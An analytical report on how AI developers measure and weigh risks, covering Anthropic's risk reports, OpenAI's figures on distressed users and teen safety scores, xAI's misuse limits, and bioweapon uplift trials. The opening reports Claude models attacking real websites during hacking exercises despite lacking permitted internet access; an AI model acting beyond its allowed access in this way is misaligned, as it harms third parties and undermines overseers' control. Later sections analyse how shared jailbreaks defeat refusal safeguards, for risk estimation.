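In February Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August it rated the risk of misalignment, a similar threat under a new name, as "low", which was an increase. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change, which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. Claude models had attacked real websites during hacking exercises in which they were not supposed to have internet access. Anthropic called this behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, since the models were still trying to solve the exercises.

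According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three of those cases led to attacks on real sites. Although that is only about one in 47,000, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe, Anthropic raised the rating because they made it less certain about its assessment. Anthropic had also failed to notice the attacks until events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests, so it cannot be sure its count is complete.

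Anthropic also now rates the biological risk in February as "low" rather than "very low", so February's risk-benefit conclusion relied on at least one rating that Anthropic later thought too favourable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights an eleven-month gap in safeguards disclosed in the same report. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000.

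The conclusion did not change. In February Anthropic wrote that if risks rose, its argument might have to rely more on its account of the benefits. The August account, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is again mostly a list of activities, including the delayed and restricted release of Mythos Preview, support for state safety laws, refusals to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and the publication of information about risks. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these claims but doubts that Anthropic can judge the overall test objectively.

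### The numbers for biological weapons

The August report gives probabilities for one threat, new biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to build such a weapon, and a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds. If it succeeds, Anthropic estimates a 5–20% chance per decade that someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. These estimates lead to a figure for the whole world, whereas the policy's standards for weapons concern whether particular users or groups become more likely to cause a catastrophe.

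Multiplying the three lowest figures gives one in 200,000, and the three highest give one in 500. With ten such groups, the chance would be between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest estimates that Mowshowitz quotes. He considers even the highest too low, partly because countries have tried to build biological weapons before.

Anthropic also points out that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. If the figure is $200 billion, one such event would cost $20 trillion. Anthropic thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage, or $200 trillion. The expected damage would then be between $1 billion and $400 billion a year.

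That is the cost of the whole threat, and Anthropic's models are responsible only for what they add to it. If they accounted for a tenth, a figure chosen only for illustration, their share would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Anthropic describes biological risk as low but not negligible, which could fit either figure. A company could easily justify $100 million a year in expected harm, but it would need a serious estimate of its benefits to justify $40 billion.

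### What outsiders have checked

Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and has redactions large enough to prevent readers from judging its conclusions. A highly capable model is one that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams, for example by fitting two years of AI progress into one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

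METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed parts of both reports. In May 2026 it published its assessment of the February section on automated research (METR 2026), along with a second version that took account of changes Anthropic was planning. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's survey evidence because its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

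The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, so they did not have the level of access it announced. They expected future reviews to have different terms. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

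Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 used nearly the same test to decide whether a model was highly capable. If later versions do too, METR's doubt also bears on whether an outside review was optional.

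All these reviews concern risk sections. The policy asks outside reviewers to consider whether a report has enough information to assess the risks, how sound its analysis is, whether they disagree with its key claims and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions. The list does not mention benefits. The policy does not stop a reviewer from treating Anthropic's claim to pass a cost-benefit test as a key claim, but METR has so far tested only the risk side of that comparison.

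### The case for judging the whole company

Anthropic's best defence starts with its decision to publish the comparison at all. Most of the criticisms above depend on information that the company chose to release, some of it embarrassing. Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the risk arguments, came to strongly support the reports for this reason. A company that published only its safety tests would give critics much less to examine.

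The choice of unit also has a justification. Anthropic is deciding whether to continue as a frontier developer, and many of the benefits it claims cannot be assigned to a single model. Its influence on legislation, for example, comes from its position in the industry. According to Axios, Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for its own work and has no plans to release it. Considered on its own as a product, Model 2 exposes society to some risk and gives the public no direct benefit, since its benefits come only through what it enables Anthropic to do.

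But if the company is the unit for benefits, it should also be the unit for harms. The count would then include the everyday harms, an estimate of the effect on rivals, and the risks from models that Anthropic must build to keep its position. A company-wide test can also hide a bad decision about one model. Suppose Anthropic's work brings benefits worth 100 and harms worth 40, for a net gain of 60. If a single model accounts for 30 of the harm and only 5 of the benefit, withdrawing it would raise the net gain to 85. The company would pass the test either way, so the test would not show whether to keep that model.

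Anthropic therefore nominally uses the same unit for benefits and risks, the company as a whole, but its coverage of the two differs. Whether fuller coverage would reverse its conclusion depends on numbers Anthropic has not published. If the expected harm from biological weapons is near the bottom of its range and everyday harms are modest, fairly small benefits would be enough to support the conclusion. If it is near the top, the Risk Reports would need to estimate the value of the activities they list.

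## OpenAI's figures on users in distress: small percentages of a very large population

Anthropic leaves self-harm and users' delusions out of its risk ratings. OpenAI has published figures on both. In October 2025 it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or emotional dependence on the chatbot, giving every estimate as a share of users or messages. None of the shares exceeds 0.15%, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the largest shares come to more than a million people each. The figures do not include an estimate of how many of those people ChatGPT harmed or helped, which is much harder to work out.

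### The October 2025 estimates

The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about an update to GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The last column below shows each share of users multiplied by 800 million, the approximate number of weekly users given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

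| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI accurately described these conversations as "extremely rare" but did not multiply the percentage by its number of users. Journalists did, and their headlines accurately reported "over 1 million".

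Adding up the last column would count some people twice, because OpenAI says some users show more than one kind of sign. The number of different people is between 1.2 million and 3 million a week.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, the figure in the first row would have grown to 630,000 people and the figures in the other two rows to 1.35 million each. Each additional 100 million users would add 150,000 people to each of those two rows. But the shares may well have changed, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed.

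### Users, messages and weeks

The message shares are three to seven times smaller than the user shares. One worrying message is enough to include a user in the weekly count, but that user's other messages, such as homework questions and recipe requests, lower the message share. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, the figures for psychosis and mania would mean about four worrying messages from each affected user. OpenAI published both shares, although the message share alone would have made the problem look smaller.

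For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Most health statistics are yearly, but no one can turn OpenAI's weekly figure into a yearly one because OpenAI did not say how many users reappear from one week to the next. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people each week, to about 62 million, if they were always different people.

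### How accurate the counts are

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what distress looks like in a conversation and how ChatGPT should respond, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It then estimated how often conversations showing distress occur in real use. OpenAI acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. It compared the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

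Two invented cases show how much this could matter. Both produce OpenAI's figure of 0.15%:

| | Fewer real cases | More real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Share of them that the system finds | 80% | 50% |
| Share of other users it flags by mistake | 0.07% | 0.025% |
| Total flagged, out of 800 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

In the first case, nearly half of the flagged users are false alarms, and in the second, the system misses a million people. OpenAI did not publish either error rate or say whether it had corrected its percentages for them, so the figure of 1.2 million is a rough guide to scale.

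### Fewer bad responses, but fewer than what?

The number of bad responses would be a better measure of ChatGPT's own effect than the number of distressed users, because it counts something the chatbot did. OpenAI gave only relative changes. It estimated that the updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% less often than the August version of GPT-5 in conversations about psychosis, mania, self-harm or suicide, and about 80% less often in those about emotional reliance.

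These percentages, like the 50% cut in colon cancer promised in the leaflet, are given without a starting level. If ChatGPT had previously responded badly to 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, a 65% reduction would lower the number of people receiving bad responses from 120,000 a week to 42,000. If it had responded badly to 1%, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200.

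OpenAI's test results cannot supply the missing information. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged 91% of the updated model's responses acceptable, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent average use. Clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesirable answers on this subject. Their agreement on which answers were undesirable ranged from 71% to 77% across the subjects tested.

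### How OpenAI counts benefits

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Comparing that figure with "0.15% of users" is a clear example of asymmetric aggregation, because one is a total and the other is a rate. In matching units, the comparison is 230 million people to 1.2 million, or about 29% of users to 0.15%, and either way the first figure is roughly 190 times the second.

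Calling this a fixed habit would be unfair to OpenAI. The two figures come from separate announcements, and the October post does not use its percentages to argue that ChatGPT's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI also states some benefits as rates per response. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers containing a factual error than an earlier model did, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. OpenAI states other benefits without any unit. *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) lists ways AI can help young people, such as practising a language or preparing for a job interview.

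Percentages also have a legitimate use. If ChatGPT gains 100 million users, the number of people in distress will rise even if the product is no more dangerous, so we can only tell whether anything else has changed by looking at the percentage.

Putting both figures in the same units shows which group is larger, but not whether ChatGPT does more good than harm, because neither figure measures how the conversations affected people. Someone who asks about a rash may get good advice, bad advice or something they could have found with a search engine. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to end their life may come away safer, in more danger or unaffected.

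### How many people would be in distress anyway

If OpenAI is criticized for putting a million people a week in danger, it can reply that many of them would be in distress without ChatGPT. In the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US government survey, 5.0% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the previous year, about 1.4% had made a plan, and 0.6% had attempted suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 345, or 0.29%, which is four times the weekly share of users OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania.

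The survey covers a year and OpenAI's count covers a week, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If every suicide plan lasted a week or less, about 0.03% of US adults would have one in an average week. If every plan lasted all year, the share would be 1.4%. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, so it is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect on suicidal planning. It is also compatible with a harmful effect, because the count leaves out everyone who never mentions a plan to the chatbot. The comparison is also rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers, and people in crisis may be more or less likely than others to confide in it.

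Because of the base rate, OpenAI's figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed 1.2 million people a week, but they don't show that the harm is small either. More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide, or about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered their risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and OpenAI's percentages could be the same in either case.

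### What it would take to measure harm and help

To tell those cases apart, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who do not use ChatGPT, or who use a different version of it. They also need to record outcomes such as suicide attempts and hospital admissions, and to follow both groups long enough for differences to appear.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, included a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed or talked to it and whether the conversations were personal, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. The trial could compare ways of using ChatGPT, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so it could not measure the effect of using it at all. It was also far too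 small to study suicide. At the world average rate, a group of 1,000 people would have about one suicide every 11 years.

A trial large enough to detect rare deaths would be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual standard of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

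If the normal suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 and ChatGPT changes it by 10%, a study would need to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year to detect the change. Suicide attempts are much more common, so at the US rate of 0.6%, about 270,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% change.

Few organisations could run even the smaller trial, but OpenAI has enough users and already compares models in live use. When it tested the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, it checked whether the new model gave more undesirable responses about self-harm than the old one. Such experiments measure what ChatGPT writes, so to learn what happens to users, OpenAI would have to ask them later or link their accounts to health records, with their consent. OpenAI would also find it hard to justify withholding a safeguard that clinicians believed in, though introducing one gradually would create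 a temporary comparison group.

Even an ideal trial would measure only a net effect. If ChatGPT led 1,000 people to attempt suicide and stopped another 1,000 from doing so, the groups with and without access to it would have the same number of attempts. Researchers would have to look separately at groups such as teenagers, heavy users and people with a history of psychosis to see who was helped and who was harmed.

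Unlike the weekly statistic, court cases give great detail about one person but no rate. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content. OpenAI responded in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are claims from opposing sides of a lawsuit, but the weekly statistic would reflect neither of them. He would have added one person to each week's count, regardless of how many messages the system flagged or how ChatGPT replied. A court can decide whether a company was responsible for a death like his, but its ruling would not show how many similar cases there are or how many people received help in time.

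### Teen safety scores: eight points or six times

OpenAI also reports risk in a much smaller unit, the test prompt, by publishing the share of prompts that a model handles safely. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the August update, gives GPT-5.6 Luna 0.984 for sexual content in tests of its behaviour with users under 18. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for newer models, followed on 7 October, and GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 in the same category.

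If that score is right, the drop looks modest, at eight percentage points. But the failures tell a different story:

| | Score | Failures per 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.984 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna (reported) | 0.904 | 96 |

The newer model would fail six times as often. Parents care about failures, and when a score is close to 1, even a small change in it can change the failure rate by a large proportion.

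Chance could explain some of the drop. In the August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the previous model, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences in the under-18 results. That suggests some of the tests were small. With 50 prompts, scores of 0.984 and 0.904 would mean about one failure and about five failures, too small a difference to rule out chance. OpenAI also warns that it changes its tests and graders over time, so scores from different system cards may not be comparable.

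OpenAI builds the tests from some of its hardest real cases, so a score of 0.904 does not mean that nearly one in ten teenagers' messages gets an unsafe reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats that the under-18 results do not estimate how often such failures happen in normal use. Suppose teenagers send a billion messages a week, one in 100,000 is as difficult as the test prompts, and the model handles all the others safely. The 10,000 difficult messages would lead to 160 failures a week with the older model and 960 with the newer one. The sixfold increase would appear in normal use only if the mix of messages and the other safeguards stayed the same.

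In the August update, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous model. The failure rate therefore tripled, and the change was statistically significant. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

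Real use can also be worse than a test suggests. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's under-18 scores with its protections for teenagers switched on, but those protections depend on ChatGPT recognising that a user may be under 18. Other protections depend on features outside the model. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But the testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that the tests did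 not reflect how its safeguards work.

The institute's testers were adults posing as teenagers, so their results also cannot show how often real teenagers receive unsafe replies. Only OpenAI can count that, and it has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

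## Misuse safeguards: from one query or one novice to all users

OpenAI's teen safety scores give the share of difficult test prompts that a model handles safely. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made a similar share a condition for release. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a model could go on the market if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's standard for weapons concerns a larger unit, the individual user or small team. But the benefits of a release go to all its users, so the matching figure is the harm that all its users might do. For deliberate misuse, that is

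expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A safeguard that blocks answers mostly affects the second term. The effect is indirect, because an answer causes harm only if it reaches someone attempting an attack and helps them succeed.

### xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20

xAI wrote its test questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The restricted ones cover steps at which xAI wanted its models to withhold detailed help, such as planning an attack or acquiring a dangerous pathogen. The company's main concern was attacks that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It did not explain how an answer rate of 1 in 20 relates to the likelihood of such an attack.

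In the same document, xAI wrote that for some kinds of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI kept both the limit and this clause on benefits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. Neither appears in the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| Version | Test for release (biology and chemistry) | Benefits clause |
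|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Yes |
| December 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Yes |
| June 2026 | Risk "acceptable", given the scale and probability of harm; no number | No |

The benefits clause generally makes it easy to count benefits across all users but risk per query. A release's expected benefits grow with its number of users, but the answer rate on a benchmark does not. If Grok's traffic doubled, the benefits and the number of dangerous answers would both roughly double, while the rate would still be 1 in 20.

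xAI's own example avoids this problem. The company might give trusted parties a model with dangerous hacking skills if that would reduce "the overall number of catastrophic events". Here the benefit and the risk are both numbers of catastrophes, so anyone with estimates of the two could subtract one from the other.

The total number of restricted queries a model answers depends on how many it receives as well as on its answer rate. Suppose users send a billion queries a day and one in a million is restricted. A model just inside the limit would answer nearly 50 restricted queries a day, or about 18,000 a year. Most of these queries would probably come from students, researchers and curious people, so most of the answers would probably not contribute to an attack. To weigh the risk from these answers against the model's benefits, xAI would have needed to estimate how many would reach people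 with harmful intentions and how much they would help those people. Without those estimates, nobody can tell whether counting risks and benefits in the same units would have changed a release decision.

The June 2026 version measures risk in better units but is harder for outsiders to check. xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm, and to releasing a model only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It has not published the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, whereas an outsider who knew the answer rate could have checked the old rule.

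### Twenty tries

A 5% answer rate sounds low, but someone planning an attack would not stop after one refusal. If every try had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one answer in 20 tries would be

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

After 60 tries it would be 95%.

Real tries are not independent, and the error can go in either direction. The same average of 5% can arise in several ways:

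| Where the 5% comes from | Users who get an answer within 20 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has its own 5% chance | 64% |
| The model always answers one question in 20 and never the others, and each user repeats one question | 5% |
| One user in 20 has a jailbreak that works on every question | 5%, but they can get everything answered |

The first case gives an attacker by far the best chance of getting any single answer, but a weapon would take many answers. If an attacker needs ten and makes 20 tries at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.64^10, or about 1%, in the first case and still 5% in the jailbreak case. A jailbreak shared by a few people can therefore be more dangerous than scattered failures that affect everyone, even when the answer rate is the same.

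Attempts also affect one another over time. A user may learn from each refusal and become more likely to succeed, or the company may ban the account and end that user's attempts. If one person publishes a jailbreak, everyone else is more likely to succeed until the company fixes it. A test on a fixed list of questions before release captures little of this. xAI said it continually tests its models against jailbreaks, but it did not specify in its rule whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks.

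### One person's chance and everyone's

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends what all developers in the industry should show once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. They should argue convincingly that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make any single user or small team "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting. Version 3.0, from February, has the same wording.

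Suppose that 10,000 people attempt a catastrophic attack each year, and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Each person is still 99.998% likely to fail, but the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, an average of one extra attack a decade. If each successful attack kills 10,000 people, that is 1,000 extra expected deaths a year, as many as in the example of the billion users.

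Whether this model meets the standard depends on the word "significantly", which Anthropic does not define. Each person's chance rose by one in 100,000, which hardly looks significant in absolute terms, but that increase doubled their chance.

The relative reading is better for protecting society because it also limits the total. If nobody's chance of success rises by more than 10%, and the number of attempts stays the same, the expected number of attacks cannot rise by more than 10%. A limit on the absolute increase doesn't limit the total in this way, because the total then depends on how many people try. With 10,000 attempts a year, a developer willing to add one attack in 10,000 years would have to keep the increase per attempt below one in 100 million. But the relative reading can be too strict. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion is a thousandfold increase, but it matters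 only if an enormous number of people try.

Both readings leave out people who would not have attempted an attack without the model. If the model encouraged another 5,000 attempts a year, the expected number of attacks in the example would be 0.3 a year.

For the separate threat of sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic uses a measure that needs no conversion because it already covers the whole world. Developers should argue that their systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic also writes in the policy's introduction that what matters to society is the risk to "the ecosystem as a whole".

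Setting the weapons standard per person is practical because a developer can test whether its model helps someone do laboratory work, but cannot count the world's would-be attackers. The wording is therefore reasonable as a test of safeguards. It is not enough for weighing benefits against risks in Anthropic's Risk Reports, where the benefits are to the world. A model could pass the weapons standard on the absolute reading and still add more harm than the company had allowed for.

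### A safety case that does the whole sum

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the total. Its hypothetical developer has to argue that an AI assistant keeps expected large-scale harm below a chosen limit, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The argument covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means that a novice works towards a catastrophe for more than two weeks.

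The estimate takes six steps:

1. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they persist before giving up, and how much damage a success would do.
2. The experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time spent, if the assistant does not exist.
3. Using tests of the model's abilities, they draw the same curve for an assistant without safeguards.
4. A red team, whose members earn money by defeating the safeguards, measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer adds the time that a real attacker would lose to account bans.
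5. The developer applies this delay to the curve from step 3. If a novice could reach a certain chance of success in 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards takes 60 days, the novice now needs 90.
6. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the expected harm without any assistant.

In symbols, the expected harm in each situation is

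*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries, including those who give up early. Safeguards work by making people run out of patience before they succeed.

In an invented example, 10,000 people make an attempt each year. Of these, 8,900 soon give up and have no real chance, 1,000 persist for six months and 100 persist for a year. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so a person achieves in a year what would take six months without them.

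| | Chance of success after six months | Chance of success after a year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |

The safeguards prevent about 95% of the attacks that the unprotected assistant would have added. The remaining attacks raise the total from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, as in the earlier example. At 10,000 deaths per attack, the assistant adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer with a limit of 100 deaths a year could not release it, despite the 95% reduction. The 1,000 expected deaths are a yearly total for society, so they are directly comparable to a yearly total of benefits.

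Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. They simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, expected harm took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. A month would be too slow for attacks that someone could carry out in days, and they leave that problem unsolved.

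Their calculation rests on six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. One of the six is that attempts are independent. The expected number of successes does not require this, as long as the average chance of success is right, but a shared jailbreak changes that average. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a jailbreak disables the safeguards in the example for the whole year. Expected successes become 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38 a year, so the assistant adds 0.28 attacks a year instead of 0.1.

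Another assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, which excludes the possibility that access to the AI model leads more people to try. The argument also covers only novices and one type of attack, so a full account of misuse would need further calculations for experts, organised groups and other weapons. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they prefer it to having no model because the developer at least has to write down a number for each step.

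### A trial with 153 novices

Experts have to estimate many of those numbers, but researchers can measure some. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But it was unclear whether such a model would let a novice do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't do before.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off for the trial, so it is better evidence about the unprotected assistant in step 3 than about a product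 with safeguards.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stands in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

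| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), a difference far from statistically significant. The difference between the groups at growing cells narrowly missed significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

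Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

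### What the trial can and cannot exclude

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The formula used earlier for suicide rates, adjusted for these higher rates, gives about 320 people in each group to reliably detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 10,000 in each group to detect an increase of one percentage point.

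One percentage point could matter a great deal outside the laboratory. Among ten million people like the participants, it would mean 100,000 more could complete the core tasks. Almost none of them would want to hurt anyone, but those who do would come from a larger pool of capable people. Researchers also could not directly test the change in the earlier example, from 1 to 2 successes in 100,000 attempts, because they would need about 2.4 million people in each group.

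The results are evidence against a very large effect. In a survey before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. A fivefold increase over the internet group is also well outside the interval.

A developer should therefore use the trial's whole range in its calculation rather than treat "no significant difference" as zero. If there would be 0.1 successful attacks a year without AI, and the pooled estimate of 1.42 applied to them, the models would add one attack every 24 years. At the top of the range, 2.62, they would add one every six years, and at the bottom they would prevent some. Applying a result from laboratory tasks to real attacks is a large extrapolation, since Hong and colleagues provided the materials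 and the laboratory, and participants never had to plan an attack or avoid the police.

The models are also well over a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. AI already has larger effects on work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though it made no clear difference on one set of long-form virology questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concludes from the two studies that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

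Developers still use small trials in release decisions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing how much the company's Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection acknowledges both limitations and used the trial as only one input to its assessment. Because the trial had so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence about whether Beam is safe to release to the public.

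### Estimates for the whole world

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) carried the calculation through to expected deaths for one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, began with about 220 million people, from biology PhDs to people with no science degree, then estimated how many could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

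In the main AI scenario, models enable another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make viruses as complex as influenza. They also help to plan attacks, and nobody adds further safeguards. The brackets give 90% ranges:

| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
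| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

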